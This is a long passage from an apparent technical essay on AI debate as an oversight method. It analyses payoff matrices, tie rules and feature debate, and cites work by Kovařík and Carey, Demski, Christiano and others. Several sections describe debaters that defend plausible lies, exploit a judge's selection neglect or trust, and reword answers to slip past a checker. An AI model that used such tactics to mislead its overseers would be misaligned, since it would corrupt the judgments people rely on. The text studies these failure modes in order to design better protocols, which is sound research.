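As in the earlier games, we can replace the whole argument about a pair of answers with a single number. This number, *v*(*x*, *y*), is the expected payoff of saying *x* against an opponent who says *y*. If the judge only picks a winner, it is the margin of *x* over *y*. The answering stage is then a matrix game in which one debater picks a row, the other picks a column, and the entry where they meet is the row player's payoff.

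Arguing second might still be an advantage, so Kovařík and Carey choose at random who argues first and otherwise treat the debaters alike. Swapping the two answers then swaps the payoffs, so *v*(*y*, *x*) = −*v*(*x*, *y*). If both debaters answer *x*, then *v*(*x*, *x*) = −*v*(*x*, *x*), so the payoff must be zero.

The random order also removes the reward for copying an error and explaining it better. In the vacation game, the debater who argued second could gain 0.3 by doing this. A debater who doesn't know the order when it answers is just as likely to argue first and lose 0.3, so it can't expect to gain.

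The value of the whole game is also zero, because each debater can secure whatever the other can. But there may be no single best answer. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games*, prove that a finite game of this kind has an equilibrium in which neither player randomises, unless every choice loses to some other choice, as in rock-paper-scissors. This can't happen with only two possible answers, since they can't both beat each other. A yes-or-no question therefore always has an unbeaten answer, but that answer may be false.

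### The crash question in three versions

The crashing-program question, with true answer T, near miss N and clearly wrong answer F, illustrates the possibilities. All the margins are invented, not taken from Kovařík and Carey.

With the original margins, T earns more than N or F against every possible answer, so a debater should say T even if it doesn't know what its opponent will say. Both debaters say T and earn zero.

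If N instead beats T by 0.2, as in the second version of the vacation game, N earns 0.2 more than T against both T and N. T earns more than N only against F (0.8 instead of 0.4). But F earns less than N whatever the opponent says, so neither debater will say F. With F ruled out, N is always better than T, so both debaters say N and again both earn zero.

In the third version, F beats T by 0.2, perhaps because the judge finds the unreachable line suspicious and the explanation of T hard to follow. T still beats N by 0.2, and N still beats F by 0.4.

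| Answer given | Opponent says T | Opponent says N | Opponent says F |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (true) | 0 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| N (near miss) | −0.2 | 0 | +0.4 |
| F (clearly wrong) | +0.2 | −0.4 | 0 |

Every answer now loses to another one, as in the cycle of vacation destinations, so each debater has to randomise. Let *t*, *n* and *f* be the probabilities with which the opponent says T, N and F. In equilibrium, all three answers must earn the same, since otherwise a debater would drop the worst of them, and they must earn zero because that is the value of the game:

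- Saying T earns 0.2*n* − 0.2*f* = 0, so *n* = *f*.
- Saying N earns −0.2*t* + 0.4*f* = 0, so *t* = 2*f*.
- Saying F earns 0.2*t* − 0.4*n* = 0, so *t* = 2*n*, which agrees with the other two.

The probabilities add up to one, so 2*f* + *f* + *f* = 1. Each debater says T half the time and N and F a quarter of the time each.

Each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so how often a debater says T depends on the margin by which N beats F. If N beat F by 0.8 instead of 0.4, F would be a riskier reply to T, and the debaters would tell the truth two thirds of the time.

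Holding the debate doesn't make the output more accurate either. In equilibrium, every answer wins half of its debates on average, so T makes up the same share of the winning answers as of the debaters' original answers. The output is right half the time whether the user takes the debate's winner or asks one of the debaters.

There is always a randomised choice that no other choice beats on average. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) points this out for the same kind of matrix and calls such a choice a von Neumann winner. It may be hard to reach, because a debater who always learns the best reply to its opponent's latest habit would cycle from T to F to N and back to T. Dudík and colleagues propose letting two copies of a learning algorithm play against each other, which is close to self-play. Suitable algorithms approach the equilibrium this way, but that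 result is about particular learning rules and does not automatically carry over to a large neural network.

The circular preferences reported in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* were fairly rare with the stronger judge, GPT-4-Turbo, which gave inconsistent rankings on about 4% to 8% of instructions, depending on which models it compared. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21% to 23%. These figures do not directly give the share of questions without an unbeaten answer. That share could be lower, because a cycle among three bad answers is harmless if a fourth answer beats all of them, or higher, because a question with many possible answers has many possible cycles.

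### Agreement on a false answer

Both debaters give the true answer, T, when T is unbeaten, and both give the false answer, N, when N is unbeaten. A user who sees only two matching answers can't tell these cases apart. With circular margins, the debaters agree three eighths of the time, and two thirds of those agreements are on T, so agreement is weak evidence that the answer is true.

These debaters know the truth and give whichever answer scores best. Real models may also agree because they make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different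 companies and had different designs.

A model's agreement with itself doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which models answered each question 50 times. On 77% of a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions. But self-play uses one network for both debaters, so they are especially likely to share a mistake, and the game gives neither a reason to look for it.

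### Truth promotion

Kovařík and Carey formalize their proposal to rate a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. They call a debate ε-truth-promoting if its output is always within ε of the truth, whichever equilibrium the debaters play and whatever the state of the world. If ε = 0, they call the debate truth-promoting.

If T counts as an error of 0 and any other answer as an error of 1, the crash debate is truth-promoting with the original margins. When N is unbeaten, the error is always 1. With circular margins, N or F sometimes wins, so the worst error is also 1, but the average error is one half. Kovařík and Carey therefore also define truth promotion in expectation, which averages over states of the world and the debaters' random choices.

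A later theoretical paper, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), counts a protocol as successful if every equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions. Both standards depend only on the final answer, not on how much the debate improved the judge's initial belief. If the truth is 1, a debate that moves the judge from 0.1 to 0.6 has the same error as one that leaves the judge at 0.6.

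### Feature debate

The matrix shows what debaters will say if their margins are known, but not how to find those margins. Kovařík and Carey calculate them for feature debate, their simplified version of the digit game. The world is a long list of features, such as the pixels of a picture, and the answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on those features, such as the probability that the picture shows a dog. Each debater answers with a number. They then take turns revealing one feature at a time, starting with a randomly chosen debater, until each has revealed *N* features.

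The debaters never lie about a feature, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it. The judge knows how likely each possible world is and updates correctly on what it learns, except that it ignores the fact that the debaters chose which features to reveal. This error is called selection neglect, and the judge in Sornwanee's model of debate makes it too.

If *p* is the judge's final belief and the debaters answered *a*₁ and *a*₂, the first debater's payoff is

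|*p* − *a*₂| − |*p* − *a*₁|

which is the opponent's distance from the judge's belief minus the debater's own. If the judge ends at 0.5 and the answers were 0.6 and 0.2, the first debater earns 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The debater with the higher answer wants to push the judge's belief up, and the other wants to push it down.

Arguing last is an advantage. Suppose both debaters argue as well as they can, and let *L* be the judge's final belief if the debater pushing down argues second, and *H* the judge's final belief if the debater pushing up argues second. *L* is never greater than *H*. Lemma 8, the paper's central result, states that the optimal answers are exactly the numbers from *L* to *H*.

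Since the order is random, the judge ends at *L* half the time and at *H* half the time, regardless of which debater gave the higher answer. So only an answer's average distance from *L* and *H* matters. For any answer between them, the two distances add up to *H* − *L*, so all of these answers have the same average distance. If an answer lies outside the interval by a distance *d*, its average distance is larger by exactly *d*. A debater's expected payoff is therefore how far the opponent's answer lies outside the interval minus how far its own does, a calculation that doesn't involve the truth.

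### Two optimal answers that are both wrong

Suppose a hall light has three switches and is on when an odd number of them are up. The judge can't see the light but knows that each switch has a 10% chance of being up, independently of the others. In fact all three are up, so the light is on, and the true answer to "How likely is it that the light is on?" is 1. Each debater may reveal one fact, either the position of a switch or something irrelevant, such as the colour of the carpet.

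| Switches revealed, all of them up | Judge's belief that the light is on |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.244 |
| 1 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1 |

The judge's initial belief that the light is on is the chance that one or three switches are up, 3 × 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.1³ = 0.244. After the judge sees one switch up, the light is on only if the other two are both down or both up, so the belief rises to 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. After the judge sees two switches up, the light is on only if the third is also up, so the belief falls to 0.1.

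If the debater pushing up argues second, it can always get the judge to 0.82 by revealing a switch if the opponent has not, and mentioning the carpet otherwise. If it argues first, it does better to talk about the carpet. The opponent then does the same, and the judge stays at 0.244. If it revealed a switch instead, the opponent would reveal another and bring the judge down to 0.10. So *L* is 0.244 and *H* is 0.82.

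The answers 0.3 and 0.8 are both optimal, even though they are far apart and both below the truth. If one debater says 0.3 and the other says 0.8, the one who said 0.8 earns 0.52 − 0.02 = +0.5 when it argues second and 0.056 − 0.556 = −0.5 when it argues first, for an average of zero. A debater who truthfully says 1 against 0.8 loses 0.16 when it argues second and 0.20 when it argues first, for an average loss of 0.18, which is the distance from 1 to 0.82.

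Because the order of arguing is random, a debater within the interval gains nothing on average by copying its opponent or differing from it. If the debaters knew beforehand who would argue second, that debater would want its answer to be as far as possible from its opponent's, and Kovařík and Carey note that it would choose randomly between *L* and *H*. In the example, its opponent could do no better than to answer 0.532, halfway between *L* and *H*, and would lose 0.288 every time.

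More debate does not necessarily help. If each debater may reveal two facts instead of one, *H* stays at 0.82 but *L* falls to 0.10, so the largest possible error rises from 0.756 to 0.9. With three facts each, the only optimal answer is 1, because either debater can reveal all three switches alone, which shows the judge that the light is on.

All three switches are up only once in a thousand cases, so a judge with accurate expectations would rarely be misled this way. A judge who wrongly believed that switches are usually down could also be misled this way in ordinary halls.

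### When the truth is guaranteed

The last step of the example is an instance of Proposition 9. If the answer depends on at most *N* features and each debater can reveal *N*, the debate is truth-promoting. One honest debater is enough, because it can reveal every feature the answer depends on and the opponent can't make the judge forget them.

The guarantee fails as soon as the answer depends on one more feature. Kovařík and Carey show that the error can then be 1, the largest possible, in the worst case, and one half on average. They give three kinds of questions that cause trouble:

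- **Unfair questions.** Suppose the question is whether every one of 100 features has the value 1, and all of them do. An honest debater has to reveal all 100, while its opponent only has to avoid revealing any. If features can take any value from 0 to 1, the judge considers it practically impossible that a hidden feature is exactly 1, so even after 99 confirmations it believes the answer is no.
- **Unstable debates.** If the hall light had many switches, each equally likely to be up or down, the judge's belief would stay at one half until the debaters revealed the last switch. The only optimal answer would be one half, though the light is either on or off. If most switches were normally down but all were in fact up, the judge would swing between near certainty that the light is on and near certainty that it is off.
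- **Distracting evidence.** A debater reveals an alarming fact that another fact would fully explain. The opponent has to spend a turn on the explanation. If each explanation takes several turns, the dishonest debater can use up the judge's patience before the discussion reaches the question.

An answer of one half is not a serious failure if the user reads it as "this debate was too short to tell", though it is still an error of one half under truth promotion. The unfair question is worse because the judge ends up confident and wrong.

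A question is easier when the importance of the features falls quickly down the list, because the debate gets close to the truth well before it has covered everything. It is also easier when the pieces of evidence are independent, like pros and cons that don't affect one another. In that case, each debater presents its strongest points, and the order doesn't matter. *L* and *H* are then the same, so there is a single optimal answer.

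That answer can still be wrong. Suppose the judge starts with even odds on a claim. Five points for the claim each double the odds, and two points against it each divide the odds by four. All seven together give odds of 32 to 16, a probability of two thirds. But if each debater can make only two points, the odds end at 4 to 16, a probability of 0.2. Both debaters foresee this and answer 0.2. The order of play has no effect here, so Kovařík and Carey's warning sign, a large advantage for whoever argues last, would not reveal the error.

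### What feature debate leaves out

A judge who allowed for selection could do better in that example. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, study a judge who announces in advance how it will pick the winner. They imagine a politician who wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage went along with higher or lower productivity. One economist has 32 supporting cases and the other has 8, but the politician has time for only four from each. If the politician just counted the cases presented, the two sides would tie at four each.

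One of their rules is to rank all possible sets of four cases at random, publish the ranking, and favour whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The economist with 32 cases can form 35,960 sets and the other only 70, so the better-supported side has a 99.8% chance of having the highest-ranked set. The ranking is unrelated to wages, but it works because a side with more evidence has more ways to meet an arbitrary demand. Unlike Kovařík and Carey's debaters, these economists do not choose which side to defend.

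Feature debate also depends heavily on the judge's ability to check the debaters' statements. According to *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025), if debaters can say anything without penalty and the judge can't verify it, even a rational judge gains nothing from a zero-sum debate. Each debater says whatever helps its side, so its statements carry no information.

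Kovařík and Carey list further limits. Their debaters argue perfectly and are equally skilled, but imperfect debaters might use new kinds of fallacies, and a more skilled debater might win with the worse answer. A real judge may start with biased beliefs, or a debater may bribe or threaten the judge. If the payoffs did not add up to zero, the debaters might agree not to expose each other. It is also unclear which real debates resemble the easy cases and which resemble the hard ones.

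They think the most promising omission to repair is that their debaters can't make broader claims. In the question about 100 features, an honest debater who could challenge its opponent would ask which feature is not 1. The opponent would have to name one, and the judge could check it. In the hall light question, a debater could claim that the first two switches cancel out and the third is up, and its opponent would have to say which part is false.

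Later protocols build on such exchanges. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), one debater breaks its claim down into smaller ones and the other challenges them. If the original claim is correct, its defender can always win by breaking down every claim honestly, and if it is false, an honest challenger wins with overwhelming probability, whatever the defender does. Honesty is therefore the best strategy against any opponent, which is a stronger guarantee than honesty being an equilibrium strategy. But some claims may need more steps than a human judge can follow, and for those the true answer could again be harder to defend.

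## Ties go to the first debater, so the second must differ

When two debaters split the reward for a matching answer, neither has much reason to question it. Another tie rule counts a match as a win for the first debater, so the second can win only by giving a different answer. Abram Demski (2020), in his AI Alignment Forum question *How should AI debate be judged?*, took this to be how debate normally works. He wrote that if the first debater has already given the best answer, the second should "select a plausible lie". Irving and colleagues never state such a rule, and say in their definition only that the two answers may be the same.

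Demski supports the rule because identical answers give the debaters nothing to learn from in training. Both debaters are usually the same neural network, so they may agree early on, while their answers are still poor, and then stop improving. Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the thread, disagreed because a draw scores zero and a win scores one, so a learning algorithm should keep looking for a winning answer instead of settling for draws. But Kosoy accepted that debaters who agree have no incentive to look for flaws in each other's answers.

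### Why the second debater picks the near miss

In the crash example, the rule changes only the payoffs for matching answers, which rise from 0 to +1 for the first debater. The calculations below apply the rule to the same invented margins as before, and are not Demski's.

| First debater opens with | Payoff if the reply is T | Payoff if the reply is N | Payoff if the reply is F | Best reply | First debater's result |
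|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | +1 | +0.2 | +0.8 | N | +0.2 |
| N | −0.2 | +1 | +0.4 | T | −0.2 |
| F | −0.8 | −0.4 | +1 | T | −0.8 |

The payoffs are again the first debater's. If the first debater says T, the second always loses by copying it, but wins 10% of the time with F and 40% of the time with N. So the second says N, and the first debater's payoff is 0.2.

This gives the first debater a stronger incentive to tell the truth than an even split does. Opening with T instead of N is now worth 0.4, up from 0.2. The first debater also keeps facing plausible lies, so it is less likely to forget how to expose them, a danger Irving and colleagues point out.

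The disadvantage is that the same network spends half its debates learning to defend near misses. In a later post, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski points out that developers then can't simply punish lying. They might use a hypothetical tool that looks inside the network and penalise it whenever the tool detects that it is working out how to mislead the judge. In the crash example, the second debater loses 0.2 on average by saying N and 1 by copying T, so a penalty below 0.8 would not stop it from lying. A larger penalty would make it copy T, leaving nothing to debate. Developers could penalise only the first debater, but the network would still practise lying in the other role.

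Demski's alternative gives up zero-sum scoring. A debater earns one point for a convincing refutation, loses two when the opponent refutes it, and may concede at any time. A second debater who hears a true answer can concede instead of inventing a false one. In the comments, Rohin Shah objected that it might also concede to a false answer, because the first debater could "refute" its correction with another falsehood. Demski agreed that this was a serious problem.

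If the judge finds N slightly more convincing than T, the first debater opens with N, and the second, who can't copy it, answers T. The second debater wins only 40% of these debates, and a user who asks the first debater still gets N. But the judge hears the true answer every time, whereas if ties were split evenly, both debaters would say N.

### If both debaters answer at once

The first debater tells the truth in the table because the second hears its answer before replying. When they answer at the same time, the first debater scores higher if the answers match and the second scores higher if they differ, so no pair of fixed answers is stable. If the first says T, the second says N. The first then switches to N, because it scores 1 for a match and only 0.2 for T against N. The second switches to T, the first switches back to T, and the cycle repeats.

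Both debaters therefore have to randomise. Let *p* be the probability that the first debater says T, and suppose it otherwise says N. Its average payoff depends on the second debater's answer:

- If the second says T, the first earns *p* − 0.2(1 − *p*) = 1.2*p* − 0.2.
- If the second says N, the first earns 0.2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 − 0.8*p*.

In equilibrium, the two payoffs must be equal, which gives *p* = 0.6 and a payoff of 0.52. Now let *q* be the probability that the second debater says T:

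- If the first says T, it earns *q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) = 0.2 + 0.8*q*.
- If the first says N, it earns −0.2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 − 1.2*q*.

These are equal when *q* = 0.4, and the payoff is again 0.52. Neither debater gains by saying F. If the second did, the first would earn 0.64 instead of 0.52, and if the first did, it would lose 0.56.

So the first debater says T 60% of the time, and the second says T 40% of the time. The first wins 76% of the time, mostly because their answers match 48% of the time. Half of those matches are on N.

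The 60% follows from a general rule. If T and N are the only answers in play and T beats N in a share *w* of debates, the same algebra gives *p* = *w*, so the first debater tells the truth exactly as often as the judge would pick T over N. If N is a near miss that T beats only 51% of the time, the first debater says T only 51% of the time, although it would always say T if it answered first.

This helps settle a disagreement in the comments on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. Shah expected both debaters to be honest when they answer at the same time. Demski had assumed that they would randomise to avoid giving the same answer, but accepted that a debater would rather draw than lose. In the crash example, Shah's prediction holds if matching answers count as a draw, and Demski's original assumption holds if the first debater wins whenever the answers match.

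### A judge who expects the second answer to be false

Even when the debaters answer in order, the rule may undermine itself. Suppose training works, so that the first debater nearly always tells the truth and the second nearly always lies. A judge who knows this has good reason to believe the first debater before hearing any arguments. Demski argues that the judge will then dismiss the second debater's objections as probable lies. Even an outright error by the first debater might look like a slip that doesn't affect its answer. But the first debater had been telling the truth to avoid losing to such objections.

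Demski uses an invented debate to illustrate the problem. The debaters argue about the sum of a long list of numbers before a judge that can add only two numbers at a time. As in the prime-counting debate, a helpful debater would give the total and the sums of the two halves, so that its opponent could name the false one. The judge rules against the first debater it catches in a falsehood. If it catches neither, it rules according to its own honest opinion.

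The first debater says the total is 92 and offers no support. The second says it is 91, the sum of 50 and 41. The first calls this a lie but won't say which of the two numbers is wrong. It explains that the judge trusts it more than the second debater, so it will win as long as it says nothing anyone can refute. It wins, and the judge never finds out whether the total is 92 or 91.

This could weaken the incentive to be honest. Suppose one of the two answers is true, and a judge relying only on the arguments would pick it 60% of the time. If the first debater has been right in 80% of past debates, the judge starts with odds of 4 to 1 in its favour. Arguments that favour the second debater shift the odds by a factor of only 1.5 (60% divided by 40%), which leaves them at about 2.7 to 1, so the judge sides with the first debater whatever the two of them say.

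The same happens whenever the first debater is right more than 60% of the time. N then gets as much reward as T, so training no longer favours the truth. The first debater's accuracy could fall to 60%, but not much further, because below that level the arguments affect the verdict again and T gets more reward. If the judge gets 95% of debates right from the arguments alone, accuracy could fall only to 95%. Real debates also vary in clarity, so a judge who trusts the first debater might still overrule it when the evidence against it is overwhelming.

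A judge who sides with the first debater out of habit would also make manipulation harder to spot. Irving and colleagues suggest that a debater who has learned to manipulate people might reveal this by suddenly winning every time it plays first, but those wins wouldn't stand out if the judge already favored the first debater.

### What to infer when nobody objects

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2018 paper, replied that the judge's conclusions should depend on how much debate remains. When no steps are left, the judge makes a best guess. When *N* + 1 steps are left and nobody challenges anything, the judge should assume that each debater could have defended each of its statements in a debate of *N* steps.

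Under this policy, a debater who supports its answer beats one who neither supports its own nor challenges the other's. The first debater in the number-adding dialogue would therefore lose if it said nothing. It has to say which half's sum is wrong, 50 or 41, and the next step covers only that half. For a list of 1,000 numbers, about ten such steps lead to a pair that the judge can add, and by then it no longer matters who answered first.

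Christiano acknowledged that the assumption is false early in training. Even at the end of training, a lack of objections shows only that neither debater expects to gain much by objecting. Christiano called the question of what the judge can infer when both answers are defensible in *N* steps "basically the open research question". Demski also worried that a debater might support its claims with circular reasoning too long for the debate to expose. Christiano answered that the judge should be very unsure of any claim that the debate never traces back to something checkable, and equally unsure of anything that depends on that claim.

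This reply handles the dialogue better than the crash example. If both debaters can defend their lines until time runs out, the judge has to guess, and knowing who answered first makes one guess look much better. Christiano did not accept the order of answers as an objection to the basic strategy or consider it very important.

### Hiding who answered first

Holding a second debate with the roles swapped would even out the payoffs, but the judge would still know who went first in each. Demski suggested keeping the order but hiding it from the judge, who would see the two answers side by side. The second debater would still see the first answer and have to give a different one.

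The answers may reveal which debater answered first. A debater could argue that its opponent's answer is just what someone would choose after seeing its own. Both debaters can say this, so it should sway the judge only if it is easier to argue when true. But a debater might be able to prove that its opponent had seen its answer before choosing if it could read the opponent's activations, the internal signals of its neural network. Irving and colleagues propose giving each debater this access because it would make deliberate lies easy to discover. Developers would then have to choose between giving debaters this access to detect lies and keeping the order secret so that the judge stays attentive.

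Kosoy proposed avoiding this by using four AI agents. Two answer the question and then drop out, and the other two argue about the answers. A coin toss that only the answerers see makes one of them the proponent and the other the opponent. At the end, the judge states how likely each answer is to be correct.

| Agent | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Proponent | The probability the judge gives to the proponent's answer |
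| Opponent | Minus that same probability |
| Each arguer | The probability of the answer it defends minus the probability of the other |

The arguers may inspect each other but not the answerers, so they cannot prove which answer is the proponent's, and the judge has to consider both.

The scheme has no explicit tie rule, so the opponent's incentive to differ depends on how much the judge trusts agreement. Suppose that in the crash example the judge gives T a probability of 0.6 when one debater answers T and the other answers N. An opponent who expects the proponent to say T does better with N if the judge would give T more than 0.6 when both debaters say it, and does better by copying if the judge would give it less.

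Another difficulty arises if the two answerers choose at the same time. Suppose the judge gives any undisputed answer 0.7. A proponent who expects the opponent to say N then gets 0.7 by also saying N, and only 0.6 by saying T. Both answerers have to randomise again, and the proponent says N a quarter of the time. Letting the opponent see the proponent's answer before choosing would solve this without revealing to the arguers or the judge who answered first.

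### Fixed sides on yes-or-no questions

Before this discussion, Kosoy had pictured debate as a yes-or-no question with one debater assigned to each side. If a coin decides who argues for "yes", the judge learns nothing from the assignment and has to rely on the arguments. A debate agenda that Anthropic drafted with New York University has a similar basic design, in which two players debate a question with two possible answers.

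Demski said that fixed sides greatly reduced the problem, but noted that it no longer makes sense to speak of a truth-telling equilibrium. Half of the debaters have to defend the wrong side, so what matters is whether the debate exposes them. The system also never learns to choose an answer, so a user can't get one without running the debate and having the judge decide.

Many questions don't fit this format either. Demski relayed Misha Yagudin's objection that the right answer to a yes-or-no question is often "it depends" or "both are wrong". For example, if a program crashes because of how two lines interact, asking whether the mistake is in one of them can lead to an argument about wording. *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question* warns that the format could even be unsafe when the only safe answer is to point out a misunderstanding in the question.

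The same post points out that users may need twenty questions to reach one answer. Finding the faulty line in a 1,000-line program takes about ten yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the range. If a separate debate settles each question, and the judge decides each debate correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, all ten verdicts are right only 35% of the time. At 60% accuracy, this falls to 0.6%.

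### What counts as a different answer

With open-ended questions, someone has to decide whether two answers match. Kovařík and Carey note that a program can forbid a debater from repeating a string of text, but only a judge can forbid it from rephrasing an earlier point. The same applies to answers, since "line 40" and "the line just after line 39" are different strings but the same answer.

Suppose the second debater rewords T, and a checker notices this with probability *d*. If the checker notices, the second debater loses 1. Otherwise both debaters defend the truth and each wins half the time, so the average loss is *d*. Answering N loses 0.2 on average, so rewording is better if the checker notices less than one time in five. Rewording becomes more attractive as the judge improves. If the judge always recognises the truth, any answer that really differs from T loses 1, so rewording is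 better unless the checker always notices.

The first debater has the opposite interest, because T against N is worth 0.2 to it and a match is worth 1. It therefore gains by persuading the judge that N amounts to the same thing as T, perhaps by arguing that the crash at line N is a symptom of the mistake at line T. This does more harm when the first debater says N and the second corrects it to T. The first can then claim that it meant T, and if the judge accepts this, the second debater loses because it told the truth.

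Two answers can also differ without contradicting each other. Demski gives the example of a question about large-scale irrigation. One debater might answer in terms of engineering and the flow of water, the other in terms of economics and who should benefit from a publicly funded system. Both answers may be true, and it is hard to say whether they compete at all. A judge who assumes that one debater must be lying could reject a good answer.

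When the answer is a number, the second debater can change it just enough to count as different. If the first debater correctly says there are 78,498 primes below a million, the second can say 78,499. This does no harm when the debate can trace any error to a single number. But if the question is how likely a bridge is to need repairs within ten years, the debaters have little to argue about between 80% and 81%. A designer could require a gap of at least ten percentage points, but that only sets the second debater's minimum error when the first is right. If the first says 80% and the judge would settle on 80%, the second has to say at most 70% or at least 90%, even if it agrees with the first.

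Scott Garrabrant suggested letting the debaters answer different questions. In Demski's account of the idea, they defend unrelated claims and the judge decides who defended theirs better, so matching answers are no longer a problem. To get an answer from the trained system, a user would ask it to defend a claim such as "You will convince me that the first answer you mention is the best one." Shah thought two answers to the same question are meaningfully easier to compare, and preferred to keep one question and either draw new answers when the two match or reward the debaters for varied answers early in training.

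## Simultaneous answers, with matches discarded, fined or discouraged

When ties go to the first debater, the judge has good reason to distrust the second. Demski accepted that simultaneous answers would remove this problem, but thought they would make another one worse. If both debaters score zero when their answers match, both should give the best answer, and neither learns which answer to give from debating identical answers. Demski also saw no fair way to make the answers differ, because a rule that favours neither debater would have to push both away from the best answer, and both would then probably be lying.

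Shah thought that developers could deal with this using standard machine-learning techniques, such as throwing away the matches, drawing rare answers on purpose, or rewarding variety early in training. Kosoy doubted that matches were much of a problem. None of the three worked out numbers. The calculations below are new and apply their ideas to the crash example with only two answers, the true answer T and the near miss N. As before, T wins 60% of debates against N, a margin of +0.2.

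### What a match teaches

In Kosoy's version, the judge picks the answer that seems more likely to be true and tosses a coin if the two answers match. Kosoy expected both debaters to be honest in equilibrium, and in the crash example they are, because T earns 0.2 more than N whatever the opponent says.

Training also has to be able to reach that equilibrium. A learning algorithm makes an answer more likely when it earns more than the alternatives. If both debaters say N, both earn zero on average, which doesn't show whether T would have earned more. They also earn zero on average if both say T, so the algorithm can't use these rewards to distinguish a true shared answer from a false one.

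Matches are common late in training, when the debaters have settled on an answer, and also early on, because one network usually plays both sides. In Ding's runs, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on most of the graduate-level science questions. Two copies would have matched on those questions at least 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Adding random noise to the network might not help for long. Demski pointed out that the noise carries no useful information about the question, so training may teach the network to ignore it.

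Kosoy argues that a learning algorithm should keep looking for something better than a draw. This holds if the network sometimes says T, but the search can be slow. Suppose each debater says N 99% of the time, so that their answers differ in about 2% of pairs. If T beats N in 60% of debates, the algorithm needs roughly 100 debates to distinguish that win rate from chance, and therefore about 5,000 pairs of answers. If T beats N in only 51%, it needs about 10,000 debates and 500,000 pairs. A real network also learns from similar questions, so it would not need this many pairs for each one. But near misses, which T beats only slightly more than half the time, would still take by far the longest to correct.

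### Discarding matches and drawing again

Shah's simplest proposal is to discard matching answers and then either draw two new answers or move on to another question. A person or an automated model would decide whether two answers match.

Drawing again preserves the incentive to tell the truth. Let *p* be the probability that one debater says T, and *q* the probability that its opponent does. Among the pairs that differ, the first of these debaters earns on average

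0.2 × (*p* − *q*) / (*p* + *q* − 2*pq*)

For any *q* between 0 and 1, this rises as *p* rises, so it always pays to say T more often.

Discarding matches can require many draws. If each debater independently says T with probability *p*, their answers differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.99 this is 1.98%, so one usable debate takes about 50 draws. A draw takes much less work than a debate, though, because it requires no arguments and no judge.

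Discarding matches also helps with Demski's worry about a judge who trusts one debater too much. Every usable debate in the example has T on one side and N on the other, and either debater is equally likely to have T, so the judge can't guess the winner from past results, even if the network gives the true answer 99% of the time. The network also keeps training against N, so it is less likely to forget how to expose N.

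Shah suggested that if nearly all draws match, training is probably finished. Demski disagreed, because a network can also give the same poor answer nearly every time. A network that gives N 99% of the time also needs 50 draws for one usable debate. If the program keeps drawing on the same question, T eventually comes up, wins 60% of its debates and becomes more common. If the program moves on to another question, training mostly skips the one with the shared mistake. A question on which the network gives T half the time produces a usable debate on every second draw, about 25 times as often.

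Even when T does come up, it may lose most of the early debates. The 60% figure applies when both debaters argue as well as they can, but a half-trained network may be unable to explain how the bad value got from line T to line N. If T wins only 40% of these early debates, drawing again makes N even more common. By the time the network could defend T, it may hardly ever give that answer. Demski listed this among the reasons why training might work against variety. Another was that most random changes to a plausible answer make it much worse.

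One advantage of discarding matches, rather than awarding them to the first debater, is that neither debater has a reason to disguise one. A debater who rewords T to get past the checker enters a debate between two true answers, which is worth zero on average.

### Drawing rare answers on purpose

Shah also suggested importance sampling for when drawing again would take too long. Rare cases are drawn more often than they naturally occur, and each is given less weight to compensate.

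If the network answers T only 1% of the time, the chance that one particular debater answers T and the other answers N is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, and the reverse is equally likely. A program can choose between these two pairs by a coin toss and hold the debate. Because it samples each pair with probability 0.5 instead of 0.0099, it multiplies the result by 0.0099/0.5 = 0.0198. On average, the results are the same as in ordinary play where matches earn zero. Every sample now leads to a debate, so about a fiftieth as many samples give an equally precise estimate. The number of debates stays the same, since ordinary play produces only about one debate in every 50 samples.

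Shah noted that this requires knowing how likely the network was to give each answer. A language model assigns a probability to each exact text, not to each answer. The debaters that Kenton and colleagues trained also reason privately before they answer. Finding the probability that such a debater answers T would require adding up the probabilities of every wording of T and every line of reasoning that leads to it. Estimating it by asking the network many times would bring back the computation that importance sampling is supposed to avoid.

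This approach also needs a source for the rare answer. For a 1,000-line program, one could draw from a list of every line. An open-ended question may have no such list, and nobody can deliberately draw the true answer if nobody has thought of it.

If a list exists, a shared false answer faces a challenge every time, however confident the network is. But the correction for rarity still slows learning. If the network outputs T once in a million times, each debate counts for only about two millionths of an ordinary one. Developers could give these debates more weight, but then they would no longer be training on the original game.

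### A bonus for variety

Shah's other suggestion was an entropy bonus, an extra reward for being unpredictable. If a debater says T with probability *p*, the entropy of its answer is

*H* = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

*H* is zero if the debater always gives the same answer, and highest, at about 0.69, if it gives each answer half the time. With a bonus of weight *b*, the debater maximises its payoff plus *b* times *H*.

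Saying T instead of N is worth 0.2 whatever the opponent does, so the debater chooses the *p* that maximises 0.2*p* + *bH*. At the best *p*, the last bit of payoff gained by saying T more often equals the bonus lost by being more predictable:

0.2 = *b* ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), so *p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2/*b*))

| Weight of the bonus, *b* | How often each debater says T | Pairs that differ | How often it says T if T wins only 51% of debates |
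|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% | 21% | 55% |
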